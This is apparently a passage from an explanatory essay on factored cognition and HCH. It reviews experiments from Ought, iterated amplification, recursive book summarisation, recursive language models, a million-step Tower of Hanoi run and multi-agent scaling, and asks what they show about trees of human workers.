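Ought had changed direction, building first forecasting tools and then Elicit, an AI research assistant that divides up tasks such as answering a scientific question from the published literature. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who co-founded Ought, called Elicit "our bet on the compositional approach". He thought this approach, in which people can understand each subtask, might be safer than training a model on the whole task, if it could be made to work equally well on large problems.

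About 1,500 people were using Elicit every month when Ought set out its plans for 2022 and beyond. *Ought's theory of change* describes the next step as dividing up harder questions, such as what assumptions lie behind an experimental result, and having other models check the small tasks. Ought also released software and a tutorial for anyone who wanted to try factored cognition with language models, and later turned Elicit into an independent company with $9 million of venture funding. People evidently found Elicit useful, but this doesn't show whether a tree of non-experts can match an expert, because Elicit's models had already been trained on a great deal of science.

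Harth doubted that Ought would manage the textbook demonstration, and his prediction has held, since Ought never published anything like it. This is partly because Ought stopped using people to study the problem. His prediction was also about what Ought would demonstrate, which isn't quite the same as what a tree can do.

A serious attempt would have been expensive. If everyone above the bottom level asks ten questions, a tree with only four levels takes 1,111 turns, nearly four times as many as the whole relay trial. Workers who took several turns would learn the material, so the experimenter would ideally need 1,111 different people who had never studied it. Unlike the people in HCH, they would not be copies of one another. Results from 288 turns in one experiment and 49 film reviews in another gave little reason for either people who doubted HCH or people who believed in much larger trees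 to change their minds.

Wentworth recalls asking Christiano in 2019 what he would do if the experiments failed, and Christiano saying that he would go back to more foundational research. In Wentworth's view, Christiano had more or less done so by 2022.

### Early models that followed a fixed division

Experiments on models avoid the cost of hiring people. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei introduced iterated amplification in 2018 and tested it on five small computing problems, with a simple program in place of the human expert. One problem was to find where an item ends up when someone repeats the same shuffle many times. To find its position after 64 shuffles, the program splits the question into two: where the item is after 32 shuffles, and where an item starting from that position would be after another 32. After six halvings, only single shuffles remain, and the problem states where a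 single shuffle moves each item. The model trained with iterated amplification learned to solve the problems at most modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on correct answers.

The researchers had written the rules for dividing these problems, so the model didn't have to invent them. The experiment showed that training can work when someone supplies a good division. It didn't test how often a person could find one.

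In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) used a version of GPT-3, an early large language model that could read only a small part of a book at a time. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book. People could correct and rate its work on a small piece without having read the entire book.

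The final summaries were usually sensible, and about 5% were as good as the average summary by a person who had read the book. Most were clearly worse, often because they read like a list of events. The fixed division explains part of this. A model summarising the first chapter of a detective story may leave out the gardener's muddy boots, because nothing in that chapter shows that they will matter in the last. The summaries further up the tree then can't include them. A person who reads the whole book will remember the boots, or at least know where to look for them.

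Wentworth complained in 2022 that a popular course for new alignment researchers taught two papers on divided work whose results depended on picking easily divided tasks and fixing the division in advance. He didn't name the papers in the text, but his description fits the two discussed here.

### Newer models and longer runs

When models could read only a few pages, researchers had to divide long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It estimated 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026) and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). A single run can now cover work that would once have required many short ones.

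Dividing the work can still help when there is too much to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep a long text outside the model. The model can write programs to search the text, cut it up and send pieces to further copies of a model. It chooses how to divide the work and can change the division after seeing the first results. The method handled texts up to a hundred times longer than the model could normally take in, at a similar cost.

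Dividing the work helped most where the answer depended on nearly every part of the text. In one test, GPT-5 had to list all pairs of entries that met some condition. It scored close to zero when it read everything at once, and 58% when it could divide the work. On short texts, reading everything at once worked slightly better. The trees were very shallow. The copies that received the pieces could not call further copies, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles a question that passes through ten levels.

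Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used far more steps in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers divided the task as finely as possible, giving each call to the model the current position and the previous move and asking for only the next move. They repeated the request for each move until one answer was far enough ahead in votes.

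Without voting, even a model that was right 99.9% of the time would make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. Voting until one answer leads by three would reduce the chance of any mistake in the whole run to about one in a thousand, assuming that there is only one tempting wrong answer and that mistakes are independent. The actual run had no mistakes. This is good evidence that voting can prevent mistakes in an extremely long chain of simple steps. But the researchers had told the model the strategy for solving the puzzle, so each call only had to apply a known rule. It did not need to understand why the strategy worked or notice that a different one might be better.

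*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by Kim and colleagues (2025) contains the most direct comparison between one model run and several. They gave single models and teams of models the same tools and similar computing budgets, and tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. The researchers chose how each team was organised, but in the centralised version one model decided how to divide the task and checked what the others sent back.

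This raised performance on financial analysis by about 81% over a single model. Models can work separately on parts of such a task, such as a company's revenue, costs and market. On planning tasks in the style of Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single model, by 39% to 70%. A player has to make some objects before making others, so each step changes what is possible at the next. A team member who receives one part of the plan needs to know everything the others have used up, and explaining this leaves less time for planning.

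### From models to people in a tree

In one respect, models are much better stand-ins for Hugh's copies than Ought's volunteers were. An experimenter can start a thousand identical copies of a model, with the same knowledge and note-writing habits. The volunteers had different training and had to learn each other's conventions in ten minutes.

But the copies also begin with knowledge that Hugh doesn't have, because a modern language model has already been trained on calculus, contract law and programming. A tree of such models could solve the hardest exercise in a textbook without any copy learning anything new, so its success wouldn't show that Harth was wrong about people. To get closer to his test, an experimenter would need a subject missing from the model's training.

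Models and people also struggle with long tasks for different reasons. A recursive language model gains a great deal from dividing its reading because models become less reliable when they read very long texts. A person couldn't hold that much text in mind either, but he can spend years with it, reread it and get better at understanding it. The model's improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much Hugh would gain, or to how he would compare with the long thinker.

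The difference between financial analysis and Minecraft planning is more likely to carry over to people, because it comes largely from the tasks. People, too, can check revenue and costs separately, but in Minecraft they have to know what is left in the store before planning the next step. For the same reason, Cotra's search for a house should be easier to divide than the invention of a new theory. However, the 39% to 70% range is no basis for estimating how much a group of people would lose, since people explain things at different speeds and forget different things.

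Equal budgets are a fair condition for someone choosing how to run a real system, but HCH has no budget limit. When divided work does worse on an equal budget, it is hard to tell whether the cause is time spent on coordination, which more computing can make up for, or a step too hard to understand in one turn, which more computing can't fix. These experiments also don't include a long thinker. Their single runs correspond to at most hours or days of human work, far less than a century spent studying one question.
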